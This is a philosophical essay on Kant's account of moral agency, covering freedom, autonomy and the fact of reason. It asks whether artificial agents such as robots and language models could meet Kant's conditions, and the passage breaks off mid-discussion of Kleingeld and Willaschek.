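# Kantian moral agency and artificial agents

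## What Kant requires of a moral agent

Moral agency is the capacity to act in ways that are open to moral assessment, so that duties, praise and blame apply to the one who acts. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave one of the most demanding accounts of it, on which a moral agent must be able to act on a law that its own reason supplies, whatever it wants. For about two decades, people working in machine ethics, the study of how machines might make moral decisions, have argued about whether a robot or a computer program could meet that standard. The debate uses a small set of terms, most of which Kant defined in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Scholars cite his works by volume and page of the Prussian Academy's edition, so 4:412 means page 412 of volume four.

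### Acting on the representation of a law

Kant writes that everything in nature works in accordance with laws, but only a rational being can act in accordance with its representation of a law, that is, on a principle it has in mind (4:412). He calls this capacity a will. Since deriving an action from a law requires reason, he identifies the will with practical reason.

Kant requires a moral agent to be able to act on the representation of a law. A thermostat closes a circuit when the room gets cold, but physical laws describe the event completely, and the device has no conception of those laws or of any reason for heating a room. A dog that fetches its lead is a harder case, because it plausibly does act on representations of some kind, and Kant defines life in *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* as the capacity of a being to act in conformity with its representations. On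 his account, though, the dog has no representation of a law. Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker (2022), *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, draw on Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* to explain that sensible impulses completely determine an animal's choice, while they affect a human being's choice without determining it. For example, a woman who has promised to help a friend move house might much rather stay in bed, but she can consider the principle that one keeps one's promises, see that it covers this morning, and get up for that reason.

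An agent's maxim is the principle on which she actually acts, whether or not it is a good one. "I keep my promises" and "I keep my promises when someone would notice if I didn't" are different maxims, and either could motivate her. The moral law requires every rational being to act only on maxims it could at the same time will to become universal laws. Kant thinks we would all act that way if reason had full control over our desires. Because it does not, the law is a command for us, which he calls the categorical imperative and formulates this way at 4:421. A maxim of making false promises when short of money fails because if everyone acted on it, nobody would believe a promise.

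"Categorical" means that the command does not depend on a further aim. Kant calls imperatives that do depend on one hypothetical. In his example at 4:415, the rules a physician follows to cure a patient and the rules a poisoner follows to reliably kill one are of equal worth as rules of skill, since each serves its purpose perfectly. Someone who gives up the purpose can ignore the rule, but no one can escape the categorical imperative this way. Competence at reaching ends, however general, therefore does not show whether an agent is subject to the moral law.

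### The shopkeeper

Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone, even a child, the same fixed price (4:397). He treats his customers honestly, but in a busy town a fixed price is also good business, so Kant sees no reason to think he acts on a principle of honesty. The merchant acts in conformity with duty, meaning that he does what duty requires. To act from duty, he would have to do it because duty requires it. Kant defines duty as the necessity of an action from respect for the law. Respect is the feeling that consciousness of the moral law produces in a finite rational being.

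The merchant's case is easy because he is selfish. Kant then considers a man who helps others because he enjoys seeing them happy, and says that this too, however amiable, has no true moral worth. The action acquires moral worth only when grief has taken away the man's sympathy and he helps anyway. Many readers find this perverse. Kant's reason, given at 4:390, is that when something other than the law produces the right action, the action's agreement with the law is contingent and precarious, and sooner or later the same source will produce a wrong one. A sympathetic person can favor the wrong person, for example, and a merchant can find that lying is profitable. Kant therefore regards a good disposition that is merely reliable as a matter of luck, and the same would be true of one in a machine.

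Nobody can apply the shopkeeper example's distinction just by observing behavior. Kant says at 4:419 that no example shows with certainty that the law alone moved someone's will, because fear of disgrace or some obscure worry may have helped, and experience cannot prove the absence of a cause. He is writing about human beings, but the lack of a behavioral test creates trouble for both sides of the dispute about machines. Spotless conduct would not establish that a machine acts from duty, and bad conduct would not show that it isn't a moral agent, since people who break their promises are moral agents too.

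### Self-legislation, persons, and all rational beings

Kant argues that a law can bind someone unconditionally only if it comes from that person's own will (4:432–433). Every earlier moral theory failed, he thinks, because it recognized that duty binds people to laws but looked for the source of those laws outside the will of the person bound. A law from outside needs something, such as a reward or a threat, to give the person an interest in obeying it. It then binds only those who care about the reward or threat, so it is a hypothetical imperative.

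Autonomy is the will's property of being a law to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes an autonomous will as the author of the law that binds it. A will is heteronomous when its law comes from something other than its own reason, whether another person or an object the agent wants. For Kant, someone who refrains from lying to keep a good reputation is heteronomous, because the object they want supplies the rule. The law that reason gives has the same content for every rational being, so autonomy does not mean making up whatever rules one likes.

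For Kant, an autonomous agent is answerable for its actions. The *Metaphysics of Morals* defines a person as a subject to whom actions can be imputed (6:223). To impute an action to someone is to judge that they are its free author and answerable for it; we do not impute a damaged roof to the storm. Benossi and Bernecker warn against relying too heavily on this definition, since it is unclear how it would apply to God. Still, it connects agency to moral standing. Kant distinguishes persons from things in the *Groundwork* (4:428): things have only relative worth, as means, while nobody may use a person merely as a means. Anyone who concluded that a machine was a moral agent in Kant's sense would therefore also have to stop treating it merely as a means.

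Kant repeatedly says that the moral law holds for all rational beings. At 4:389, for example, he writes that the command not to lie is not valid only for human beings. His reason is that moral laws are absolutely necessary, and nothing absolutely necessary could rest on the peculiarities of one species. He therefore derives them from the concept of a rational being in general, and rejects theories that base morality on human feeling, such as the moral sense theory of the Scottish-Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson. A theory based on specifically human sentiments could exclude a machine simply because it is not human. On Kant's theory, whether a machine could be a moral agent depends instead on whether it has the right kind of reason.

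Kant did not ask whether an artificial being could be a moral agent. The non-human rational beings he has in mind are God and other holy wills. At 4:428 he divides beings whose existence depends on nature, not on our will, into persons and things, so the division does not cover a manufactured being with reason. His silence does not establish that he would count such a being as a person, but his criterion there is reason, and he does not mention origin as a second one.

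### Artificial agents

In this report, an artificial agent is a manufactured system that selects actions without step-by-step human direction. The category is wider than robots. Benossi and Bernecker require a robot to have sensors, on-board intelligence and actuators, which rules out anything that is only software. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, counts a chess program as an agent, though not a moral one. She responds to the objection that the programmers really make the moves by arguing that the program plays far better than they do, and that they could not determine in advance which move it will choose. This is a good reply to the claim that programmers pick each action, but it doesn't address who chose the goal of winning.

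Artificial agents get their behavior in different ways. In a rule-based program, a programmer writes down conditions and responses, such as refusing a withdrawal if the account is overdrawn. Anyone who can read the code can find the line responsible for a given behavior. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. After many repetitions, the network can continue almost any text, including text that nobody would want it to produce, so developers train it further using feedback. People, or other models given written guidelines, rate its answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer that score well more probable. If the model then refuses to help with fraud,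 the refusal results from the parameters as a whole rather than from a line of code that forbids it. When developers connect such a model to tools, so that it can run programs or send messages, it becomes an artificial agent in the sense just given.

In *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) use the field's terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" for two ways of giving a system values. Designers work top-down when they program ethical principles in, and bottom-up when they let the system acquire them by interacting with people. Language models combine the two, since developers may write the principles in plain prose but rely on training to give them any effect.

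Engineers call many of these systems autonomous, which causes much confusion because Kant uses the word differently. For Kant, autonomy concerns the source of the law on which an agent acts. Engineers mean that a system works without outside control, as when a robotic vacuum cleaner, Misselhorn's example, gets round the house unsupervised. In a related usage that Benossi and Bernecker take from a standard AI textbook, a robot is autonomous to the degree that it learns from its own percepts instead of relying wholly on what its makers put in. Both are forms of operational independence, which a person can lack and still be autonomous in Kant's sense, as a prisoner is even when guards control every hour of his day. Operational independence doesn't guarantee Kantian autonomy either, since a swindler with no one to stop him may act heteronomously all his life.

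Kant holds that rational beings set themselves ends, but Benossi and Bernecker point out that he assigns the capacity to set arbitrary ends to our "humanity" and the capacity to give ourselves moral laws to our "personality." Autonomy requires the second capacity, so Misselhorn's description of Kantian autonomy as setting oneself ends is not quite right. A machine that chose its own goals would not be autonomous for that reason alone.

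Much of the literature classifies machines on a scale that the American philosopher James Moor set out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Philosophy Now, 2009). Ethical impact agents are machines whose operation has ethical consequences, which includes almost any technology. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. Chakraborty and Bhuyan give the example of a cash machine that dispenses the correct amount. Explicit ethical agents have general principles of conduct and adjust or interpret them to fit the situation. Full ethical agents make ethical judgments across a wide variety of situations, can often justify them, and reason about ethics as capably as humans do. A machine may belong to more than one category. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses the scale's value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

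Moor's scale and Kant's distinction measure different things, but Misselhorn tries to align them by placing explicit agents between the prudent merchant and the person who acts from duty. Unlike the merchant, such a machine would identify the morally relevant features of a case as such and act as a result of processing them. Yet it would not act from duty, since on her view it has neither a will nor inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. The comparison helps describe the engineering, but I doubt that Kant's account allows for an intermediate position. He contrasts two ways of determining a will. If the machine has no will, it does not fall between the merchant and the person who acts from duty, because the merchant already has everything a moral agent needs and merely uses it poorly.

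### The conditions in dispute

The dispute depends on four conditions, the first of which is having a will. The agent has to act on its representation of a principle, whereas a thermostat only behaves as a principle describes. Kant calls the will a kind of causality that belongs to living beings insofar as they are rational (4:446), but he defines life as acting on one's representations, so this restriction concerns representation rather than biology. Benossi and Bernecker find it implausible that robots act on representations of rules rather than just following them blindly. This was easier to say of the robots of 2022 than of language models that can state a rule, apply it to a new case and cite it as a reason. An agent can state a principle without acting on it, as hypocrites do, but Benossi and Bernecker's claim now needs more argument than an appeal to plausibility.

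The agent must also be independent of alien causes, which Kant calls freedom in the negative sense, and must give itself its own law, which is freedom in the positive sense. For an artificial agent, the programmer is the obvious candidate for both an alien cause and an alien lawgiver. Kant holds that an agent cannot meet one condition without the other, since he argues that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same (4:447). Later writers often treat the two conditions separately, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

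Kant also requires imperfect moral agents to be susceptible to obligation, which he defines at 4:439 as the dependence of a will that is not absolutely good on the principle of autonomy. Such a will experiences the law as an "ought" because something in it can oppose the law. A holy will necessarily agrees with the law, so it has no oughts. Misselhorn denies that machines have anything that could oppose the law. Benossi and Bernecker disagree, and note that a self-driving car may have to trade off a rule protecting human life against a rule for passenger comfort. This conflict would be the kind Kant describes only if one rule came from the car's own reason and the other from something the car wanted.

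## The sensible world, the intelligible world and the negative concept of freedom

Kant holds that a moral agent must be able to act on its own law, whatever it wants. He also holds that every event in nature, including human actions, follows from earlier events according to laws. He developed his theory of freedom over three books in an attempt to keep both beliefs. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argues that they do not contradict each other. In the *Groundwork*, he argues that a rational being has to regard itself as free. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he argues that our awareness of the moral law entitles us to say that we are free.

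### The third antinomy

For Kant, an antinomy is a pair of opposed claims that reason seems able to prove equally well. The *Critique of Pure Reason* contains four, and the third concerns freedom. Scholars cite this book by the page numbers of its first and second editions, marked A and B.

The thesis is that natural causes cannot account for everything that happens, so there must also be a causality of freedom. Kant proves it by assuming the opposite. If there are only natural causes, then whatever happens follows from an earlier state. That state must have come into being, because if it had always existed, its effect would always have existed too. So it too follows from an earlier state, and the series runs back without end. But the law of nature is that nothing happens without a sufficient cause, and Kant thinks a series with no first member never supplies one. There must therefore be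 a power to begin a series of events without being determined by an earlier cause in time. He calls this power transcendental freedom.

The antithesis is that there is no freedom and everything happens according to laws of nature. If something had the power to act freely, it would first be in a state of not yet acting, and nothing in that state would account for its then acting. Two successive states of one thing would therefore have no causal connection. If that could happen in nature, we would lose the regularity by which we tell experience from dreaming. The defender of the antithesis adds that freedom could not have its own laws, because a freedom determined by laws would just be nature. Kant had to answer this last point in the *Groundwork*.

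The proof of the thesis is the weaker one. Arthur Schopenhauer objected that an event has a sufficient cause if the state just before it is enough to produce it, whether or not the series of earlier causes is complete. This seems right, and it would mean that the idea of natural causation does not require us to look for a first beginning. But Kant also cares about the conflict because, as he says in his remarks on the thesis, the absolute spontaneity of an action is the proper ground for imputing it to someone. On his view, if the antithesis were the whole truth, we could not impute anything to anyone.

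Kant's example of a free act is getting up from a chair (A450/B478). If someone does this freely, the decision begins a new series of events. It is a beginning in causality, though not in time, because the decision follows earlier events without arising from them. Kant means more by freedom than the absence of outside force, since a wound-up turnspit also moves without it.

### One action, two characters

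Kant's solution depends on his view that space and time are forms of human perception and do not belong to things apart from it. The sensible world consists of things as they appear in space and time, all subject to natural causation. The intelligible world consists of things as reason thinks of them apart from those conditions, and we have no theoretical knowledge of it. Interpreters disagree about whether these are the same things that appear to us or different ones.

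In the first two antinomies, about the extent of the world and the divisibility of matter, Kant rejects both sides. An earlier time or a smaller part is always another member of the same series, so it makes no sense to look outside the series. But he argues that a cause need not be the same kind of thing as its effect, so a series of causes in time could have a ground that is not in time. The antithesis would then be true of appearances, while the thesis might be true of things in themselves. He thinks freedom can be defended in no other way: "if appearances are things in themselves, freedom cannot be upheld" (A536/B564).

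He explains this through a cause's character, meaning the law by which it produces its effects (A539/B567). A person has an empirical character, which other people learn from her conduct. Her actions follow from this character and her circumstances as regularly as any other natural event. If we could investigate human choices exhaustively, Kant says, we could predict every one of them with certainty (A550/B578). She may also have an intelligible character, which is the ground of the empirical one. Because it is not in time, nothing in it begins or ceases, and no earlier event can determine it. We can say that she herself begins her effects in the sensible world, even though each of them also follows from earlier events there.

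Kant's example in the *Critique of Pure Reason* is a malicious lie that has caused some confusion in society (A554/B582). We can trace the lie to a poor education, bad company, a temperament insensitive to shame, and whatever provoked the liar that day, just as we would look for the causes of a natural event. Even if we believe we have found all the causes, we still blame the liar, and not for his upbringing or temperament. We set his whole history aside and treat the lie as if it began a new series of events, because we think reason could and should have determined him to act otherwise. Kant says explicitly that the example does not confirm the theory.

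To support the claim that reason is a cause, Kant points to the word "ought" (A547/B575). Nature contains only what is, was or will be, so asking what ought to happen in nature is as absurd as asking what properties a circle ought to have. However many desires we have, they produce only wanting, never an "ought". When we hold ourselves to an "ought", we represent reason as able to produce actions that may never have occurred. Kant adds that we know ourselves partly through acts of thinking that we cannot attribute to the senses, whereas we have no grounds for supposing that lifeless or merely animal nature has such a faculty.

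The timelessness of the intelligible character creates a problem. Kant says that a different intelligible character would have produced a different empirical character (A556/B584). But natural laws tie the liar's empirical character to his education, and his education to events before his birth. For him to have refrained from lying under the same laws, those events would have had to be different too. His freedom to refrain therefore seems to make him responsible for much of what happened before he was born. Kant does not address this problem. He says only that we cannot explain why an intelligible character yields the particular appearances it does, and that we have no right to ask.

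Kant ends his discussion of freedom in the *Critique of Pure Reason* by denying that he has established its reality, or even its possibility (A558/B586). He holds that a concept can be free of contradiction even though nothing of that kind could exist, and that we can never learn from concepts alone whether a certain sort of cause is really possible. He claims to have shown only that causality through freedom is "at least not incompatible with nature". The resolution of the antinomy therefore removes one reason for believing that nobody could be free, but gives no reason to believe that anyone is. In a footnote Kant also accepts that the real merit or guilt of actions, even our own, remains entirely hidden from us (A551/B579).

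### From the negative definition to the positive concept

The third section of the *Groundwork* begins with the negative definition of freedom as the will's independence of alien causes (4:446). Kant says that this definition yields no insight into what freedom is, since it specifies only what does not determine a free will.

Kant derives a positive concept of freedom from the negative one. A cause produces its effects according to a law, so a free will must have a law too. This is his answer to the defender of the antithesis, who took freedom to be lawlessness. In nature, something else always determines a cause to act. A free will cannot be determined this way, so it must give itself its own law, which is autonomy. Such a will acts only on maxims that can also be universal laws. This is what the categorical imperative requires, so Kant concludes that a free will and a will under moral laws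 are equivalent.

Most of the doubt concerns the last step. Someone might grant that a free will has its own law but ask why that law couldn't be to get as much satisfaction as possible. Kant would reply that this principle takes its content from whatever the agent happens to want, so nature would be giving the law (4:444). If no object of desire can be the source of the law, only the law's form, its universality, is left. This reply works if everything an agent wants counts as alien to her will. Kant offers no new argument for that assumption here, and readers won't grant it if they think some of a person's desires are as much her own as her reason is.

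Even if the equivalence holds, it shows only that the moral law binds us if we are free. Kant himself says that if we presuppose freedom, morality follows from it by mere analysis of the concept (4:447), but he has not yet given any ground for presupposing freedom.

### Acting under the idea of freedom

Kant next claims that any being that cannot act except under the idea of freedom is "actually free in a practical respect" (4:448). An idea, in his technical sense, is a concept of reason that nothing in experience can match. He means that all the laws that would bind a free being are valid for this being, just as if someone had proved its freedom theoretically. He does not claim that a theorist could verify its freedom, and he explains in a footnote that this approach spares him from having to prove freedom theoretically.

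He then argues that every rational being with a will is in this position, because reason cannot consciously take direction from elsewhere in its judgments. A juror who comes to believe that a drug is producing her verdict may still say "guilty", but she can no longer regard the verdict as a conclusion she has drawn from the evidence. To judge at all, she has to take herself to be judging on grounds. Kant thinks the same holds when reason settles what to do, so a rational being can regard its will as its own only under the idea of freedom. He means this to cover all rational beings, so evidence about human psychology would not be enough for him.

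The argument can be resisted at two points. The first is the move from judging to acting. A being might have to regard its thinking as free and yet suspect that only its desires ever move it to act, and the juror's case does not remove that suspicion. Kant deals with this by stipulating that the reason he is speaking of is practical, meaning that it can bring about its objects. The second is the move from having to think of oneself as free to being bound as a free being would be. A man who cannot shake the belief that he signed a contract will regard himself as bound by it, but he isn't bound if he never signed. Kant could answer that the man can in principle check whether he signed, while an agent cannot decide what to do without the idea of freedom, so for her the question of whether she is really free does not bear on the choice she has to make. This is a good answer to the agent, but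 a less good one to an observer who wants to know whether she is under obligations.

### The suspected circle and the two standpoints

Kant himself admits that this argument gives no satisfactory reply to someone who asks why he should submit to the principle of acting only on universal maxims (4:449–450). He also suspects that the argument may have been circular, in that we assumed we are free in order to think of ourselves as under moral laws, and then concluded that we are under moral laws because we had assumed we are free. Freedom and self-legislation are both autonomy, he says, so neither can be the ground of the other. The argument would only have shown that the two concepts are equivalent, which Kant compares to reducing fractions of equal value to their lowest terms.

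Kant's argument is not obviously circular. At 4:448 he starts from judgment and does not mention morality. But he does assume that reason can move us to act, and if the only evidence for that is our sense of moral obligation, the suspicion of circularity is fair.

Kant tries to escape by asking whether we take a different standpoint when we think of ourselves as free causes than when we look at our actions as events (4:450). His argument begins with perception. The senses give us objects only as they affect us, so we know appearances and have to assume that something unknown lies behind them. A person likewise knows herself through inner sense only as she appears to herself. But she also finds in herself reason, a capacity that does not consist in being affected. The understanding is active too, but it can only bring what the senses supply under rules, while reason produces ideas that go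 beyond anything the senses could supply (4:452). A rational being must therefore count itself as belonging to the intelligible world as well as the sensible one. It can consider its actions as falling under natural laws from one standpoint and under laws grounded in reason alone from the other.

Kant concludes that he has escaped the circle, because we now have a reason for regarding ourselves as free that does not come from morality (4:453). He can also explain why the moral law takes the form of a command. If we belonged only to the intelligible world, all our actions would conform to the law, and if we belonged only to the sensible world, they would all follow desire. Since we belong to both, our actions ought to conform to the law. The "ought" is what we necessarily will as members of the intelligible world, and it seems like a demand only because we also belong to the sensible world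 (4:455). As support, Kant claims that even the most hardened scoundrel wishes he were honest when he hears examples of honesty, although he expects no gratification from it (4:454).

The account still has a gap where the juror's case had one. The spontaneity Kant finds in reason is that of forming ideas, and someone can have it without reason ever determining what she does. Kant adds the premise that the intelligible world contains the ground of the sensible world and its laws, and infers that the intelligible world's law has authority over the will. But if appearances have grounds in the intelligible world, all of them do, including the appearance of a stone, so the premise does not explain why a person should put reason ahead of her desires. It is also a strong claim about a world with which, two pages earlier, Kant says we have no acquaintance.

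### Where inquiry stops

In the last part of the *Groundwork*, Kant limits these claims. Reason may think itself into an intelligible world, but it would overstep its bounds if it tried to perceive or feel itself there (4:458), and overstep them further if it tried to explain how freedom is possible. We can explain only what we can trace back to laws whose objects we could meet in experience, and freedom is not such an object (4:459). We can therefore only defend freedom against a fatalist who declares it impossible, by pointing out that he treats the human being only as an appearance and assumes without argument that there is nothing else to consider.

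For the same reason, we cannot explain how we come to take an interest in the moral law, or how a mere thought with nothing sensible in it produces a feeling, as the law is supposed to produce respect. Kant says that the law interests us because it is valid for us, and that it would be heteronomy if the law were valid because it interested us (4:460–461).

Kant says that the intelligible world signifies only a "something" left over when we have excluded everything sensible from the grounds that determine the will (4:462). The thought of it serves to keep us from taking the sensible to be all there is. Kant says he knows that there is something more to him, but he is not further acquainted with it. He ends the book by saying that although philosophy cannot comprehend the unconditional necessity of the moral law, we can at least comprehend why it is incomprehensible (4:463).

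Kant has a positive concept of freedom in every one of these books, although passages like this suggest that we know freedom only negatively. He comes close to saying so in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:226), where he writes that we know freedom only as a negative property in us, that of not being necessitated by sensible grounds. But this limit applies to theoretical knowledge of freedom, not to the concept. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he describes freedom as both independence of empirical conditions and the power of originating a series of events (A554/B582). In the *Groundwork*, he derives autonomy from the negative definition. Even at 4:458, where he calls the thought of the intelligible world negative, he adds that it is positive in a single point, because it includes a causality of reason, the capacity to act on maxims that could hold as universal laws. So Kant can say what a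 free will would do and what its law would be. In 1785, however, the only ground he could give for believing that one has a free will was the self-activity of thought.

### The fact of reason

In the second *Critique* Kant starts from the moral law instead. He imagines a man who claims that his lust is irresistible when the opportunity arises (5:30). The man could obviously control himself if there were a gallows in front of the house and he would be hanged on it as soon as he had satisfied his lust. Kant then supposes that the man's prince threatens him with the same death unless he gives false testimony against an honorable man. The man may not venture to say whether he would refuse, but he must admit without hesitation that he could. He judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to, and so recognizes a freedom in himself that he would never have known of without the moral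 law.

When the man in the example gives up his pleasure to stay alive, a stronger desire overrides a weaker one, which could also happen in a clever animal. When the prince demands that he lie, the man's love of life favours lying, and Kant supposes that nothing else he wants outweighs it. If he can still refuse, something other than desire must be able to determine what he does. A determinist will reply that the man only believes he could refuse because he does not know all the causes at work in him. The example does not refute this. It is meant to show what the man is committed to once he accepts that he ought to refuse, and someone who thinks that people have no such obligations can reject the conclusion.

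Kant calls our consciousness of the moral law a fact of reason (5:31). We cannot derive it from anything prior, such as a consciousness of freedom, because we have no such consciousness to start from. It is not an empirical fact either, since no one can learn from observation what he ought to do. It forces itself on us. Some readers are disappointed that the argument stops here, since this seems to put the theory's most controversial claim beyond argument. Others emphasize that Kant's word, *Faktum*, can also mean a deed. Kant gives them some support in the preface to the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where he says that pure reason, if it is really practical, proves its reality by what it does (5:3). On that interpretation, the fact of reason is more something reason does whenever a person tests a maxim against the law than a datum we come across.

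Starting from the moral law raises the old suspicion that the argument is circular, which Kant addresses in a footnote (5:4n). Freedom is the *ratio essendi* of the moral law, the ground of its being, because without freedom we would not find the law in ourselves. The moral law is the *ratio cognoscendi* of freedom, the ground of our knowing it, because without the law we would never think ourselves justified in assuming freedom. These claims are no more circular than saying that a fire causes smoke and that we know about the fire from the smoke, though we can also observe a fire directly, which we cannot do with freedom.

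Kant returns to the negative and positive concepts of freedom at 5:33, where he can now connect them to the moral law. The first *Critique* had left a place vacant for an unconditioned cause, but Kant could not say there what such a cause would be like or whether one existed. The moral law fills that place because it specifies how the cause operates, namely by determining the will through the condition that its maxims have the form of universal law (5:48–49). Kant says the law proves not only that freedom is possible but that it really belongs to beings who recognize the law as binding on them (5:47).

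Although this is a positive claim about real beings, Kant denies that it extends our knowledge. He says that practical reason gives reality to freedom, but only for practical use (5:6). To have theoretical knowledge of a cause, we would need some intuition of it, that is, some way in which it is given to us, and we have none outside space and time. The man facing his prince learns that he can refuse and what principle he would be acting on if he did, which is enough to act on. He does not learn how his reason could move his tongue, or anything he could use to explain or predict his conduct. A historian who studied his refusal afterwards would rightly look for its causes in his education and temperament.

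Kant's use of "cause" here is open to an objection. In the first *Critique* he argued against David Hume that we may apply the concept of causality to objects of experience because experience would be impossible without it, and this seems to give us no right to apply it elsewhere. Kant answers that the concept comes from the understanding, not from experience, so we can think of a cause outside experience. We cannot know anything through that thought unless something gives it content, which the moral law does in the practical case.

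### Whether Kant changed his mind

Kant seems to reverse the direction of his argument between the *Groundwork* and the *Critique of Practical Reason*. In the *Groundwork* he argues from freedom to the moral law, and several times he calls his argument a deduction, his term for a justification of a concept's or principle's validity (4:447, 4:454, 4:463). Three years later he says that no deduction of the moral law is possible, that the search for one was in vain, and that the law instead serves as the premise for a deduction of freedom (5:47). Karl Ameriks has argued that Kant did reverse his position, giving up on deriving morality from a freedom established without it. Dieter Henrich found more continuity, because he thought the *Groundwork* already falls short of a deduction in the strict sense.

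Kant does not announce any change. He says that the second *Critique* presupposes the *Groundwork* only for a preliminary acquaintance with the principle of duty and a formula for it, and otherwise stands on its own (5:8). This would be a strange way to describe a work whose main proof he still relied on, though it is no retraction. Those who see continuity can also cite the footnote at 4:448, where he already declines to prove freedom theoretically, and the admission at 4:461 that no human reason can explain how pure reason can be practical. They are right that he never claimed to explain freedom, but at 4:453 he did claim to have found a ground for it that does not presuppose morality. That claim is hard to reconcile with his statement in the second *Critique* that we would have no justification for assuming freedom without the moral law. A reader who finds the argument from the spontaneity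 of thought convincing can grant freedom to a being on the basis of its reasoning, while on the later view the being must also recognize the moral law as binding on it.

### Three readings of the two worlds

Everything so far depends on Kant's distinction between the sensible and intelligible worlds, which he describes in different ways within a few pages. The main readings are each based on something he wrote, but they disagree about what a complete causal explanation of an action by a person or a machine would leave open.

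The oldest reading takes the two worlds to be two sets of objects. Things in themselves exist outside space and time and affect us, and appearances are the representations that result. P. F. Strawson interpreted Kant roughly this way in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966) and considered the resulting doctrine incoherent. The statement at 4:453 that one world contains the ground of the other fits this reading well, since a ground is normally distinct from what it grounds. The reading also makes clear which objects are free, since things in themselves have the power of freedom and appearances lack it. Its main difficulty is that it divides the agent in two. The person we arrest and question is in the sensible world and could not have done otherwise, while the free cause is a timeless object that we never encounter. It is unclear why the guilt of the timeless object should justify punishing the person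 we arrest, or what makes them the same person.

Henry Allison, in *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* (1983) and later work, argues that there is one set of objects, which we can consider in two ways. We consider a thing as it appears when we include the conditions under which human beings can know objects, such as space and time, and as it is in itself when we leave them out. Kant says at 4:457 that "the very same thing" is subject to certain laws as an appearance and independent of them in itself, and in the second *Critique* he speaks of one and the same subject, the human being (5:6n). Allison thereby avoids the divided agent. But it is hard to see how leaving something out of consideration could make anyone free. A man weighs the same when we ignore his weight, and if natural causes really determine his action, they still determine it when we ignore them. Allison responds that the objection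 assumes that the causal description is the single true description of the action, independent of any way of considering it. He denies that any description has this status. This is consistent, but someone who came to Kant wondering whether the liar could really have told the truth may feel that Allison has refused to answer.

Christine Korsgaard, in essays collected in *Creating the Kingdom of Ends* (1996), takes the two worlds to be two standpoints that a person occupies for different purposes. We take up the theoretical standpoint to explain and predict events by their causes, and the practical standpoint to decide what to do. When deciding, we have to regard ourselves as free, because we cannot treat the outcome as already settled by causes and wait to see what happens. Like Allison, she does not posit a second set of objects. But his distinction applies to any object of human knowledge,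 including a stone, whereas hers depends on deliberation, which stones do not engage in. The best textual support for her reading is the argument at 4:448 and Kant's remark that the concept of an intelligible world is "only a standpoint" which reason must take in order to think of itself as practical (4:458).

Korsgaard's reading requires the fewest beliefs about things we cannot know, but it also gives the least weight to Kant's claim in 1788 that freedom *really* belongs to those who recognize the law, since a belief that deliberation requires could still be an illusion. The reading is also harder to apply to other people. When we blame the liar, we are not deciding whether to lie, and the lie is already an event whose causes we can investigate. Korsgaard replies that holding someone responsible is itself a practical matter. We decide to deal with the liar as someone we can reason with,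 and in doing so we regard him as free, rather than first discovering that he was free and then blaming him. Her reply makes imputation depend partly on us, and it leaves open what about a being, if anything, would make it a mistake to treat it this way.

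## The view that a machine's law always comes from someone else

Korsgaard's reading of Kant leaves open what, if anything, would make it a mistake to treat a being as free. For machines, a common answer is that their principles are never their own, because an engineer either writes them in or picks the data and goals from which the machine learns them. If so, a machine is heteronomous by construction.

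Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, argues roughly that an artificial intelligence acts heteronomously if a human being determines what it does. Without autonomy, on this argument, it has no access to the moral law, and so has neither moral understanding nor a sense of duty. But other people also determine much of what a child does, and Kant does not infer that the child will grow up without autonomy. An argument that applies only to machines must identify a difference between them and us, either in how they get their principles or in what they can do with them afterwards.

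### The alien hand

In their chapter in Kim and Schönecker, Benossi and Bernecker doubt that a robot acts on its representation of a rule at all, but they think it would lack autonomy even if it did. They consider two conceptions of giving oneself the law. On the more demanding one, an autonomous being helps to author the moral law. On the less demanding one, it does not author the law but gives it binding force by making it valid for itself. They conclude that a robot can do neither. Whether engineers hard-wire the law or the robot learns it empirically, the law ultimately comes from what Kant calls an "alien hand". The robot also seems unable to make the law valid for itself.

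A natural reply to this view is that nobody wrote the rules a learning system ends up with. Kant dismissed a similar reply, that an action is free as long as its causes lie inside the agent, as a "wretched subterfuge" (5:96). If engineers chose the learning procedure, the data and the standard of success, a learned rule may be inside the machine only the way a spring is inside a clock.

Benossi and Bernecker give little argument for their claim about binding force. The best argument for it is probably a comparison between robots and people. Suppose an engineer gives a robot the rule never to lie. The robot can state the rule, apply it to new cases and cite it to explain why it told the truth. It could do the same with a rule to lie whenever lying is advantageous. Nothing in the robot favors one rule over the other, so the rule against lying has authority over it only because the engineer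 chose it. If Kant is right, people are different, because a boy raised by thieves to steal can still work out that he ought not to, without anyone retraining him.

The strongest form of the heteronomy argument that I can find depends on the premise that nothing in the robot could count against a bad rule, rather than on where the rule came from. Such a robot would be heteronomous even if it had acquired its rules by accident. But if something in the robot could count against a bad rule, the robot might not be heteronomous, even if an engineer had written all its rules. Benossi and Bernecker move from saying that robots *seem* unable to make the law valid for themselves to saying that they cannot possibly be autonomous. They also say that we have no idea what it would take to build a robot that met Kant's conditions. Our ignorance is a good reason to doubt that any existing robot meets them,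 but it does not show that none could.

### Whether anyone makes the moral law binding

Benossi and Bernecker mistakenly attribute the less demanding conception of autonomy to Kleingeld and Willaschek's *Autonomy Without Paradox* (2019). Correcting this changes the argument. Kleingeld and Willaschek explicitly deny that the moral law gets its binding force from self-legislation. They mention Kant's distinction between the author of a law and the author of the obligation to obey it (6:227) only because other interpreters use it to defend the view they are attacking.

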